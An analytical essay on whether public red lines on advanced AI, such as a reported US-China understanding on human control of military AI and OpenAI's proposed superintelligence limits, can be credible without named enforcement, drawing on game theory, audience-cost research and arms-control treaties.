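# Public Red Lines on Advanced AI: Can a Commitment Be Credible Without Naming How It Will Be Enforced?

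## What a public red line on AI says and what it leaves out

A red line is a publicly stated limit that the speaker says is unacceptable to cross. Governments have long drawn red lines around borders and weapons. Politicians, scientists and technology companies now draw them around artificial intelligence, to mark what AI systems should never be able to do or what people should never do with them.

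Two statements from November 2026 are typical. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Ten days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. Neither Bessent nor OpenAI named anyone who would enforce the limits.

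Other people have to decide whether to rely on statements like these. A Chinese general may feel he can risk keeping a human, who is slower than a machine, in his own chain of command only if he believes the American half of the understanding. A rival AI company faces much the same choice about slowing down. When, if ever, does such an audience have good reason to believe a commitment whose makers have not explained how it will be enforced?

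### Uses, behaviours and dangerous capabilities

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched around the UN General Assembly of September 2025, lists candidate lines. The organisers separate lines on how people use AI from lines on how AI systems behave. A ban on handing nuclear launch authority to a machine is a line on use, and it restricts users. A ban on systems that copy themselves without a human's permission is a line on behaviour, which restricts the companies that build them.

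Red lines on behaviour often depend on a dangerous capability, meaning something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if a person misused it or if the system did it unprompted. A system can have such a capability without ever having used it. The campaign's examples include finding and exploiting software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and carrying out a whole cyberattack on well-defended infrastructure without human help. The campaign also lists systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, and systems that out-persuade human experts and manipulate large populations at once. The organisers offer these as illustrations, endorse no particular line, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

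Limits on AI capabilities are awkward to enforce because the usual tool is punishment after the fact. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, accepts that fines and criminal penalties may deal with some harms. But it argues that they cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control, so developers should have to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line. That seems right for the worst cases, where nobody may be left in a position to punish. Punishment afterwards is still somewhat useful against fraud or an ordinary break-in.

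### Threats, pledges and what makes them believable

Credibility is the degree to which the audience expects the speaker to follow through. If a parent announces "one more shout and we all go home" just as the food arrives, the children doubt the threat because they know the parent would rather stay and eat.

Athenarium's *Commitments, threats, and promises* works through the same problem as a small game in which an Alliance threatens war if an Empire expands. The Empire reasons that once it has expanded, the Alliance will do better by keeping the peace than by fighting. So the Empire expands and the Alliance puts up with it, leaving the Empire with a payoff of +10 and the Alliance with −10. Even if the Alliance meant its threat when it made it, the threat fails because the Empire can work out what the Alliance will want to do later.

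The Alliance was attempting deterrence, which means keeping someone from an act by making them expect to lose by it. Ticket inspectors deter fare-dodgers even on days when they are not on the train. The logic has little to do with scale. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to found the study of such bargaining, applied it to cases ranging from nuclear "massive retaliation" to taking the right of way from a taxi.

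A threat is a statement that the speaker will penalize another party for crossing a line, such as "Block my driveway again and I'll call the tow truck." Deterrence by threat also needs an assurance that a party that complies won't be penalized. If the neighbour expects the tow truck wherever he parks, he has no reason to move the car. People tend to leave the assurance unspoken, which is harmless in a driveway dispute but can make deterrence fail between armed states that distrust each other.

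A pledge is a statement that the speaker will itself refrain from crossing a line, as when a tenant says that he won't smoke in the flat. (Books on game theory usually speak of a "promise", by which they mean an offer to reward someone else for good behaviour. A pledge in the sense used here concerns the speaker's own conduct.)

Threats and pledges fail in different ways. *credible commitments*, a set of notes from the University of California, San Diego, observes that a threat hurts its maker when it fails to influence the other side. A threat that works does its maker little harm, because it never has to be carried out. A pledge burdens the speaker for as long as it is kept, because the speaker must give up whatever lies across the line. Someone who has made a threat is therefore tempted not to carry it out, while someone who has made a pledge is tempted to cross the line. A threat holds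 only if the target would suffer for ignoring it, and a pledge only if the speaker would suffer for breaking it.

Threats and pledges also differ in how easily outsiders can tell when they have failed, and for AI this difference probably matters more. An empty threat tends to be exposed, as when a car blocks a driveway all afternoon despite a tow-away sign and no truck comes. A broken pledge can stay hidden because the party that broke it usually holds the evidence, as when a tenant who promised not to smoke does so with the window open. An AI company knows what its unreleased models can do and an army knows how much its software decides, but outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. A pledge about what happens inside a laboratory or a command post therefore generally needs an inspector, whereas a threat can work without one if the line is easy to see.

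Both November statements are closer to pledges than to threats. Bessent described two governments each holding back. OpenAI mostly proposed standards for the whole industry, but it also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. The main question about either statement is what consequences would follow from breaking it and who would bear them.

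### Five questions for any commitment

A fully specified commitment leaves the audience with an answer to each of these:

1. What does it forbid?
2. Who judges whether a breach has happened?
3. What follows a breach?
4. Who carries that out?
5. When may the parties change or drop the commitment?

Specificity, in what follows, means how far a commitment answers them. The terms that settle the fifth question are its exit clause.

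The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers all five. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a standing body in The Hague, sends inspectors, and the member states sitting in its councils decide whether a state has broken the rules. If one has, Article XII allows the members to suspend its rights under the treaty, recommend joint measures against it, and take grave cases to the United Nations. Article XVI lets a state leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

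| Question | Chemical Weapons Convention | US-China understanding | OpenAI's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons | Major military operations with no human involved; no definition of "major" or "involved" | Superintelligence too far beyond people; no figure for "too far" |
| Who judges a breach? | Inspectors report, member states decide | Blank | Blank |
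| What follows? | Suspension of rights, joint measures, referral to the UN | Blank | Blank |
| Who carries it out? | Member states and the UN Security Council | Blank | Blank |
| When may it change? | Amendment by the members; exit on 90 days' notice | Blank | As confidence in safety and human capabilities grow; nobody named to decide |

The first blank in the US-China column is the text itself, because the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. Beijing's public version is also broader and vaguer than Bessent's. Xi spoke of ensuring that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Volny's *O životě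 a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. So Washington and Beijing give different answers to even the first question. The same Czech article notes that Bessent's version leaves unclear whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would count as human involvement or whether someone must confirm each strike.

Even an honest judge could not find a country in breach of a red line whose key terms are undefined. Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University, has urged the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* explains that without one, both countries could say that humans remain in charge while allowing their machines very different amounts of freedom.

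OpenAI said slightly more. It suggested a way to measure capability and said that developers should have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold, which at least implies that a developer who can't do so should stop. It did not say what the thresholds were, who would judge the demonstration, or what would happen to a company that went ahead regardless. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced. That is candid but a little odd, because the company had earlier suggested who might act as judge. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. That too was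 only a proposal, but it shows that OpenAI already had ideas about how to fill the gaps it left in 2026.

The fifth question is in tension with the other four. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, gives two conditions for an effective commitment: others must be able to observe it, and the speaker must be unable to reverse it. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one of them removes his own steering wheel. A limit that its author may revise as confidence grows fails the second condition. But a permanent limit would be unwise for a technology that changes every few months, and the chemical weapons treaty also lets states leave. The treaty adds a procedure for leaving, under which a state must explain its reasons and give the others three months' notice so that they have time to react.

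Answering all five questions does not by itself make a commitment credible, because the named enforcer must also be willing to act. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, after OPCW investigators had concluded that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons. Much heavier penalties had to go through the Security Council, where Russia, Syria's ally, held a veto.

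### Two intuitions about unenforced lines

Many people will first react to the two right-hand columns by dismissing these statements as empty words. The speakers gave up nothing by making them and, as far as anyone can tell, would face no penalty for going back on them, while crossing the line would bring large and immediate advantages. On this view, an unenforced line can also do harm by reassuring people who ought to be asking for inspectors. Recent conduct gives this suspicion some support, though less than it first appears to. Leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing more advanced models after their chiefs had publicly called for a slower pace, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. But a call for everyone to slow down is not a pledge to stop alone, and OpenAI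 says that it did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, putting itself at a real disadvantage to its competitors.

The opposite intuition is that a line can change behaviour before anyone has agreed how to enforce it. In Schelling's battlefield example, as *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* retells it, a retreating army has to make a stand somewhere, and if a river crosses its path, the attackers may come to expect it to retreat no further than the river. The river works without enforcement because it stands out and each side knows that the other has noticed it too. A public red line might likewise give rivals who can't yet agree on inspections a shared place to stop. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* relies on a similar idea when it describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which hostile states can agree. It calls for eventual enforcement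 through a treaty, national regulators with power to punish, and an international body to verify compliance, but it also calls for agreement on the lines by the end of 2026, long before most of these arrangements could exist.

The campaigners rightly cite the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as proof that rivals can agree during a cold war. But the treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, a founding member, ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. Unlike a breach of a ban on laboratory work, an army crossing a river is easy for the other side to see. Coordination without an enforcer is plausible when a line is that clear and each side would rather stop than fight on. "Major military operation" and "evolving limits" are not yet that clear, and what either would forbid takes place mostly out of sight.

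## Why anyone would believe a public statement: signalling theory and its tests

Schelling's river works as a stopping point because both armies would rather stop. With many red lines, one side would rather carry on while everyone else thinks it has stopped. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make and break without losing anything. How far anyone should believe such a statement depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's. A hiker who warns others that the bridge ahead is down has no reason to lie, but an angler who tells a rival that there are no fish upstream has an obvious one.

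*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number that a receiver doesn't. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender can credibly reveal only a range that contains the number, not the number itself. The closer their preferences, the more informative her message can be.

Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the score, and the company wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, a company with a model at 50 would report 40. The regulator would learn to add 10, the company would lower its figures further, and before long the regulator could learn nothing from them.

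A less precise report can still be believed. The company can truthfully say either "under 70" or "over 70", and the regulator will set restrictions in the middle of the named range, at 35 or 85. A company whose model scores exactly 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from each, so it has no reason to prefer one answer. Companies with lower scores do better by saying "under 70", and those with higher scores do better by saying "over 70". If the restrictions the two sides wanted were only 5 points apart, the company could credibly report one of three ranges. If they were 25 or more points apart, the regulator would learn nothing from what the company said.

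A speaker may be vague because nobody would believe a more precise statement. Because Washington and Beijing would both suffer if a machine started a war by mistake, each may learn something about the other from even an unbacked statement that humans will stay involved. They would learn much less from each other's unbacked claims about how capable their military AI is, since each could gain by misleading the other.

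The company in the example is reporting a fact it already knows. Threats and pledges, such as the Alliance's threat against the Empire, are harder to believe because they depend on what the speaker will want to do later.

### Costs that make words believable

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader's own public can make a threat more credible than cheap talk. If voters think less of a leader who threatens in public and then backs down, backing down carries a penalty, which researchers call an audience cost. A leader who would face that penalty is more likely to carry out the threat, and a rival who understands this has more reason to take the threat seriously. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, since their voters can vote a leader out.

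*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways of making a statement credible. Tying hands means creating a cost that the speaker will pay only if they break their word, as when someone bets a colleague £500 that they will finish a marathon. Sinking costs means spending money in advance that can't be recovered. When a restaurant owner spends a fortune on fittings, for example, diners may infer that she expects to be good enough for them to return. A government ties its hands by making a public threat and sinks costs by mobilising troops.

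Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model. If a small troop movement were enough to persuade a rival, leaders with no intention of fighting would order one too, because they would lose little by it, and rivals would stop being impressed. A leader who is willing to fight therefore has to do something that would not be worthwhile for a bluffer. Once rivals expect that, a smaller gesture can do harm, because it suggests that the leader was unwilling to make the larger one.

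In the model, leaders also do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, because they are penalised only if the threat fails and they back down. But tying hands makes war more likely, because a leader who would be penalised for backing down may have to fight over something she would otherwise have conceded.

Real leaders often send half-hearted signals, and Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't seem to apply in every real case. One possible reason is that real signals have more than one effect. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible again.

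Another reason is that the available audience costs may be too small. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that a large enough audience cost either keeps bluffers from making a threat or forces them to carry it out. When the cost is small, irresolute leaders can make the same threats as resolute ones and still back down. The rival can't tell them apart, so it sometimes tests a leader who means it, which starts a war that a larger audience cost would have prevented. In the model, a state can even do better when its largest possible audience cost falls, so staking a little more reputation on a threat doesn't always help.

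Leaders may also dislike being bound by their commitments. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on the subject, argues that scholars have misread the Cold War by describing alliance treaties, small garrisons in exposed places and public threats as devices that forced governments to act. He thinks governments carefully kept their freedom to stay out of the wrong war, because such a war could have killed hundreds of millions of people. If he is right, leaders may leave blanks in a typical red line mainly because they want the freedom to decide later, rather than because of haste or poor drafting.

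A government ties its hands most completely when it gives the decision to a machine. Reiter recalls that Stanley Kubrick consulted Schelling for *Dr. Strangelove*, a film about a computer that automatically destroys humanity if anyone attacks. The Soviet Union later built a system, known as Dead Hand, to automate part of its nuclear retaliation. In recent survey experiments, British MPs and members of the public found nuclear threats more credible when AI was involved in carrying them out, but only in limited circumstances. A government that agrees to keep humans in control of its weapons therefore gives up a possible source of credibility for its threats, which makes the agreement somewhat more of a sacrifice than it looks and somewhat more tempting to break.

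Sawada and colleagues suggest a way for a state to signal resolve when audience costs are small. The state could fix in advance, by law or through an automated system, which visible step it will take at each level of resolve, while remaining free to fight or back down afterwards. The American DEFCON scale, which attaches military preparations to levels of alert, has some of these features. The step can be minor, because the rule gives it its meaning and rivals only have to recognise it. This mostly shifts the credibility problem to the rule, though, because rivals still have to believe that the state will follow it when it could gain by bluffing.

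### Four kinds of cost, and one experiment on each

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon had named only two of four types of costly signal. The speaker can bear the cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether the speaker follows through.

Quek calls the two missing kinds of cost installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs come later whatever happens, such as the yearly bill for running a military base abroad after the cost of building it is sunk. Reducible costs come first, but the speaker recovers some of them by following through. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if their bags are already packed, because they would have to pack anyway to leave. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy evacuated military families from the US base at Guantanamo. This made his threat easier to believe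 because it reduced what the United States would lose in a war, even though it did nothing to help win a battle.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the same four types to AI policy. It also counts a company's decision to hold back a product as a possible costly signal.

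| Type of cost | When the speaker pays | Diplomatic example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | In advance, whatever happens | Building a base abroad | Building facilities to test AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later, only if the speaker breaks its word | Threatening war in public | Promising in public to test AI models |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Running the base for years | Keeping up checks on AI systems and on the chips that run them |
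| Reducible | In advance, with some of it recovered by following through | Evacuating families before a possible war | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

Quek then tested whether people respond to these costs as the theory predicts. In December 2017 he used Amazon's online labour marketplace to show 1,707 American adults a scenario in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

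| Average credibility score | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types of cost, a low cost did not raise credibility. Scores fell slightly, though the drops could have been chance. This fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal reveals the speaker's lack of resolve. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs did raise credibility, but the gain from a high installment cost over no cost could also have been chance. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. Quek guesses that this is because people find it natural for someone to try to recover money they have already put down.

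The direction of the results in the table is probably more reliable than their size. Every participant in the "no cost" column had read, in effect, that the threat carried no cost, yet the four groups' averages range from 3.11 to 4.45. Phrasing the same fact differently changed opinion more than a high tied-hands cost did.

Costless threats can also be credible. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read that the threat had cost nothing still found it credible. In earlier games that Quek ran with real payoffs, 51% of an online sample and 56% of a sample from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology backed off after a costless threat. Neither experiment shows how many people would have backed off without a threat, so it is hard to say how much effect the threats had.

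### An illustration: what a vague line does to a threat

A small calculation shows where specificity enters. The numbers are invented, and only the way they move together matters.

Suppose a speaker has drawn a line and someone has crossed it. Let *v* be what the line is worth to the speaker, *c* the cost of enforcing it, and *a* the audience cost of letting a breach pass. The audience will only punish inaction if it agrees that a breach occurred and that the speaker owed a response. Let *L* be the chance that it does. The speaker enforces the line if

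*c* ≤ *v* + *La*.

Specificity raises *L*. If the speaker has said exactly what is forbidden and what will follow, *L* is close to 1. If the speaker has forbidden a "major military operation" and threatened "consequences", *L* is much lower, because the speaker can plausibly claim that the operation wasn't major or that a letter of protest was the consequence.

Suppose that *v* = 20 and *a* = 50, and that the rival knows only that *c* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. When *L* = 1, the speaker enforces whenever *c* is at most 70, so enforcement is 70% likely. When *L* = 0.2, the limit drops to 30, so enforcement is 30% likely. Now suppose that the rival would gain 20 by crossing the line.

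| | Chance of enforcement | Expected loss from a penalty of 40 | Expected loss from a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line (*L* = 1) | 70% | 28 | 70 |
| Vague line (*L* = 0.2) | 30% | 12 | 30 |

With a penalty of 40, the clear threat deters the rival because the expected penalty of 28 exceeds the rival's gain of 20. The vague threat doesn't deter it. The break-even point is *L* = 0.6, where enforcement is 50% likely. A speaker who can't get *L* above 0.2 would need an audience cost of 150, rather than 50, to reach the same point.

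With a penalty of 100, the vague threat works, since a 30% chance of losing 100 is worse than giving up a gain of 20. This is the best case for a vague threat, but harsher penalties usually cost more to impose, as Schelling saw with "massive retaliation". If multiplying the penalty by two and a half also multiplies the possible cost of enforcement by two and a half, so that *c* runs from 0 to 250, the chance of enforcement falls from 30% to 12%. The rival's expected loss is then 12 again, which is less than the gain of 20. A harsher penalty therefore makes a vague threat work only if the speaker can impose it at fairly low cost.

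A speaker who plainly cares about the line can be credible even if an audience would do little to punish backing down. Raising *v* from 20 to 80 makes enforcement 90% likely even when the line is vague. For example, people expect a government to defend its own capital without considering whether voters would punish it for failing to do so.

Similarly, a speaker keeps a pledge if the gain from breaking it is at most *La* plus the expected formal penalty, which is the size of any fine or sanction multiplied by the chance that someone imposes it. Here *L* is just the chance that the audience finds out about the breach and agrees that the speaker broke its word.

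If *a* = 50 and the pledge is clear and visible, the speaker resists any temptation worth up to 50 without a formal penalty. If the pledge is vague, with *L* = 0.2, the speaker resists only temptations worth up to 10. Deterring a breach that would gain the speaker 30 then takes an additional expected penalty of 20, such as a fine of 100 that a regulator has a one-in-five chance of imposing. An enforcer can therefore partly make up for vagueness, though a regulator also needs defined terms to establish a breach.

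The gain from breaking an AI pledge could also be enormous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a United States that has promised not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries and then becomes able to dominate them. They doubt that such dominance is likely, but rivals may fear it. An aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. To rule that out, the government would have to lose more from breaking the promise than it would gain from dominance, and ordinary audience costs look small beside that gain. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

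Their conclusion is less bleak than this suggests. Rivals are unlikely to be sure that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Americans would want to exploit it. A promise may be enough if it reassures a rival enough that a preventive attack no longer seems worth the risk, even if it doesn't settle all of those doubts.

### Do people punish broken words?

The calculation depends on *a* and *L*, and researchers have tried for about twenty years to find out whether audience costs exist. Michael Tomz ran the standard experiment in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He gave more than a thousand American adults a story in which one country invades another. In one version the president stays out, and in the other he threatens to push the invaders back and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both versions, but disapproval of the president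 was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat.

That effect is real, but not every participant who disapproved was objecting to a broken promise. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger point out in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some people dislike a president for threatening war in the first place. They designed an experiment to separate the two complaints and concluded that earlier work had probably overstated how much people care about inconsistency.

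Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents can also change the size of the audience cost through rhetoric alone. They compared the approval a president loses by backing down with what he loses by fighting, and found that in some circumstances he would do better with the public by fighting a war he wasn't going to win, which suggests that a leader can tie his hands tightly if he wants to.

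All of this concerns threats, but most AI commitments are pledges. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy et al., 2015) argues that if people care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. In its survey experiment, which built on Tomz's, the president lost support for breaking such a promise, but lost more for abandoning a threat. Part of the difference came from how people treated new information. This is only mildly encouraging for anyone relying on promises of restraint, since the penalty exists but seems to be weaker for pledges, the case that matters most here.

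One experiment tested the effect of vague commitments using nuclear threats. It showed 1,001 American adults invented social media posts by a President Smith about an expected North Korean chemical attack. One group saw only a warning that an attack was coming. A second group also read that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming and devastating", with all military options on the table, and a third read that Smith would strike back with nuclear weapons. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith responded with either nuclear or conventional force.

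When Smith used only conventional force, people who had read the vague threat approved of him about as much as people who had read no threat. Those who had read the explicit threat approved significantly less. In the terms of the illustration, vagueness reduced *L* to nearly zero. Participants had still understood the hint, because in a follow-up they rated nuclear retaliation as only slightly more likely after the explicit threat than after the vague one, and that difference could have been chance. The vague threat let Smith raise similar expectations without risking the same penalty, which is an obvious attraction of leaving a response unstated.

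This does not show that vague commitments carry no penalty. President Smith still retaliated with force, so he barely backed down. A president who had promised devastation and then done nothing might have fared worse. The participants were also Americans judging their own president, and a rival's generals may interpret the same words differently. In another survey experiment, people judging a threat from the outside found it more credible when it was more precise, but less credible when the leader justified it by saying that the country's reputation was at stake. The second finding is awkward for a theory in which staking a reputation is what makes a threat credible.

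Laboratory experiments on oaths suggest that listeners understand the value of precision. Participants believed a speaker under oath only when the speaker had no room to hide a lie. The conditions were artificial, but an AI pledge leaves plenty of such room if its terms are undefined and outsiders can't see the work it covers.

Politicians seem to read costly signals in much the same way as everyone else. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament and found that both tying hands and sinking costs affected how resolved they judged a leader to be, as was the case with the public. This answers the common objection that surveys of ordinary people tell us little about decision-makers, but leaves open whether people respond to an invented crisis as they would to a real one.

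### What happened in real crises

Historians and political scientists have mostly found little evidence of audience costs in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which the mechanism worked as the theory predicts. Leaders thought it unwise to commit themselves through unambiguous threats. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched an earlier speech, and they worried about national honour whether or not anyone had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats didn't recognise the domestic pressure to follow through that was supposed to make those threats credible. Where audience costs did appear, the public had usually favoured a hard line already.

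The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar verdict after studying a dozen crises between great powers. Quek reports that Trachtenberg struggled to find a case in which the mechanism had played much of a role. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, examined the statistical evidence. It found that the data scholars had used to show that democracies make more effective threats contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Using a new collection of demands backed by military threats between 1918 and 2001, Downes and Sechser found that democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

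Defenders of the theory have a reasonable reply to the historians. If audience costs are large, sensible leaders avoid them, either by carrying out their threats or by never making threats they might have to abandon, so we would rarely see a leader punished. This is probably part of the explanation, but it makes the theory hard to test. It also supports the critics in practice, because if leaders are careful to avoid binding threats, most of the threats that rivals hear aren't binding.

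The reply to Downes and Sechser is that autocrats may face audience costs too, perhaps from generals or party elites instead of voters. In that case, equal success rates show only that democracies have no special advantage. An experiment with 1,404 Americans offers some support. Participants who imagined being the target of a foreign threat recognised that the other country's leader would suffer at home for backing down, and they thought a dictator would suffer about as much as an elected leader. However, Americans' answers are weak evidence of how a dictator would interpret an American threat, so Snyder and Borghard's doubt about authoritarian targets stands.

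If audience costs were the main reason threats are believed, public threats should also impress rivals much more than private ones, since only public threats have an audience. In a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min instead found that private statements had more effect than public ones. They used more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to compare what Soviet leaders said and did with how the White House judged their resolve. Actions affected those judgements most and public statements least, partly because public statements contained so much noise.

 

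That evidence deserves more weight than a small effect in a survey, because it comes from officials with a real war to worry about. It still comes from a single crisis, and the Soviet leadership had no voters to answer to. But officials who follow AI today hear many speeches, interviews and posts about what must never happen, and a public red line has to stand out from them.

### Does a broken promise follow the speaker?

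Other governments, like voters at home, may remember when a government breaks its word, and they may stop believing it. Fear for their country's reputation has led leaders into wars they might otherwise have avoided.

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that the fear of losing credibility by backing down is mostly misplaced. On his account, leaders in a crisis consider whether the other side has the power to carry out its threat and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to its record. From 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin and let them pass. Western governments kept taking him seriously, which they should not have done if past bluffs destroyed credibility. Press attributes their response to the growth of Soviet nuclear power.

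Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed with Press in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They argued that others infer a country's interests partly from its record, so it makes little sense to treat "interests" and "reputation" as competing explanations. They also thought Press was wrong to look for reputation's effects during crises. By the time a crisis begins, the rival has already decided that the country is worth challenging, and a good reputation helps mainly by preventing that decision. Their statistical analysis found that a state's behavior in past disputes was closely connected to whether others started new ones with it.

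The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A record of backing down may invite a challenge, but once it comes, leaders may look mainly at power and stakes. Reputation would then affect how often rivals test a red line more than it affects what they believe during a confrontation.

Most of this research concerns a reputation for resolve, which makes threats more credible, but pledges depend on a reputation for restraint. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested whether breaking a commitment to peace makes a country's later promises less credible. In a survey experiment, 1,515 American adults read about hypothetical military build-ups by China and Japan. Breaking a commitment did reduce the credibility of the country's next one, and the damage was greater for China, a rival, than for Japan, an ally. Participants still wanted to cooperate with an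 untrustworthy country on shared problems. That is encouraging for cooperation on AI accidents, but it also means that a government can break its word and keep some of the benefits of being trusted.

A government's reputation is also an imperfect guide to what it will do later. Patell and Guest point out that the people who run a government change, and that the same people may want different things once they have more power. A rival might trust the current administration but still refuse to rely on its promise about a technology that will mature under the next one.

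They identify a further weakness when AI could give a state overwhelming power. Countries punish broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, which assumes they will still be able to refuse. A company that quietly skips a safety test this year may need the same customers and regulators to trust it next year, but a state that expected to dominate its rivals permanently by breaking its word would have much less reason to care what they thought of it.

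## Where the line is: vague limits and the difficulty of measuring AI capability

A parent who tells a teenager "be home by eleven, or else" has set a clear limit without naming the punishment. "Come home at a reasonable hour or you're grounded for a week" names the punishment but leaves the limit vague. A teenager given that second rule can come home at 11:40, argue that the hour was reasonable, and avoid being grounded. He may also have meant to obey and misjudged what his parent considered reasonable.

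If a red line is vague, people can't tell what counts as a breach, which is a different problem from a vague response, where they can't tell what the penalty would be. A vague line weakens the assurance as well as the threat, because a party that wants to comply can't tell which actions are safe. It also limits how high *L*, the chance that the audience would hold the speaker to its word, can be, even if the speaker has described the penalty exactly.

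Governments that threaten sanctions tend to be more specific about the demand than about the punishment. In a dataset covering 1971 to 2000, 74% of sanctions threats were specific about what the target had to do, and 47% were specific about the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often, but this link is only suggestive, since governments may find it easiest to be specific when they are asking for something small.

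### Why "none" is easier to hold than "not much"

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that limits in war hold best when they mark a difference in kind rather than degree. The main armies of the Second World War largely refrained from using poison gas on each other's troops. Enemies could both arrive at a rule of no gas without communicating, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom. Other rules, such as gas for defenders only, might have been just as humane, but each side would have had to guess that the other had picked the same one.

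The boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons works in a similar way. A small nuclear bomb may do less damage than a large conventional raid, but everyone would notice the first use of one. Once an army has used a little gas or one small nuclear bomb, it has no obvious place to stop before using much more, so a defender has good reason to resist even a minor breach. Nothing comparable happens when a driver passes a speed limit of 30, and a driver doing 33 expects the police to let it go.

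Even a conspicuous red line needs someone to enforce it. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and everyone who paid attention knew about it.

### How small steps get past a line

The political scientist Dan Altman's theory of international crises centers on gaps in red lines. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a contest between a challenger who wants to take something without a fight and an opponent who draws lines to prevent it. The challenger's main tool is the fait accompli, a gain taken so quickly, or in so small a step, that the other side must accept it or escalate.

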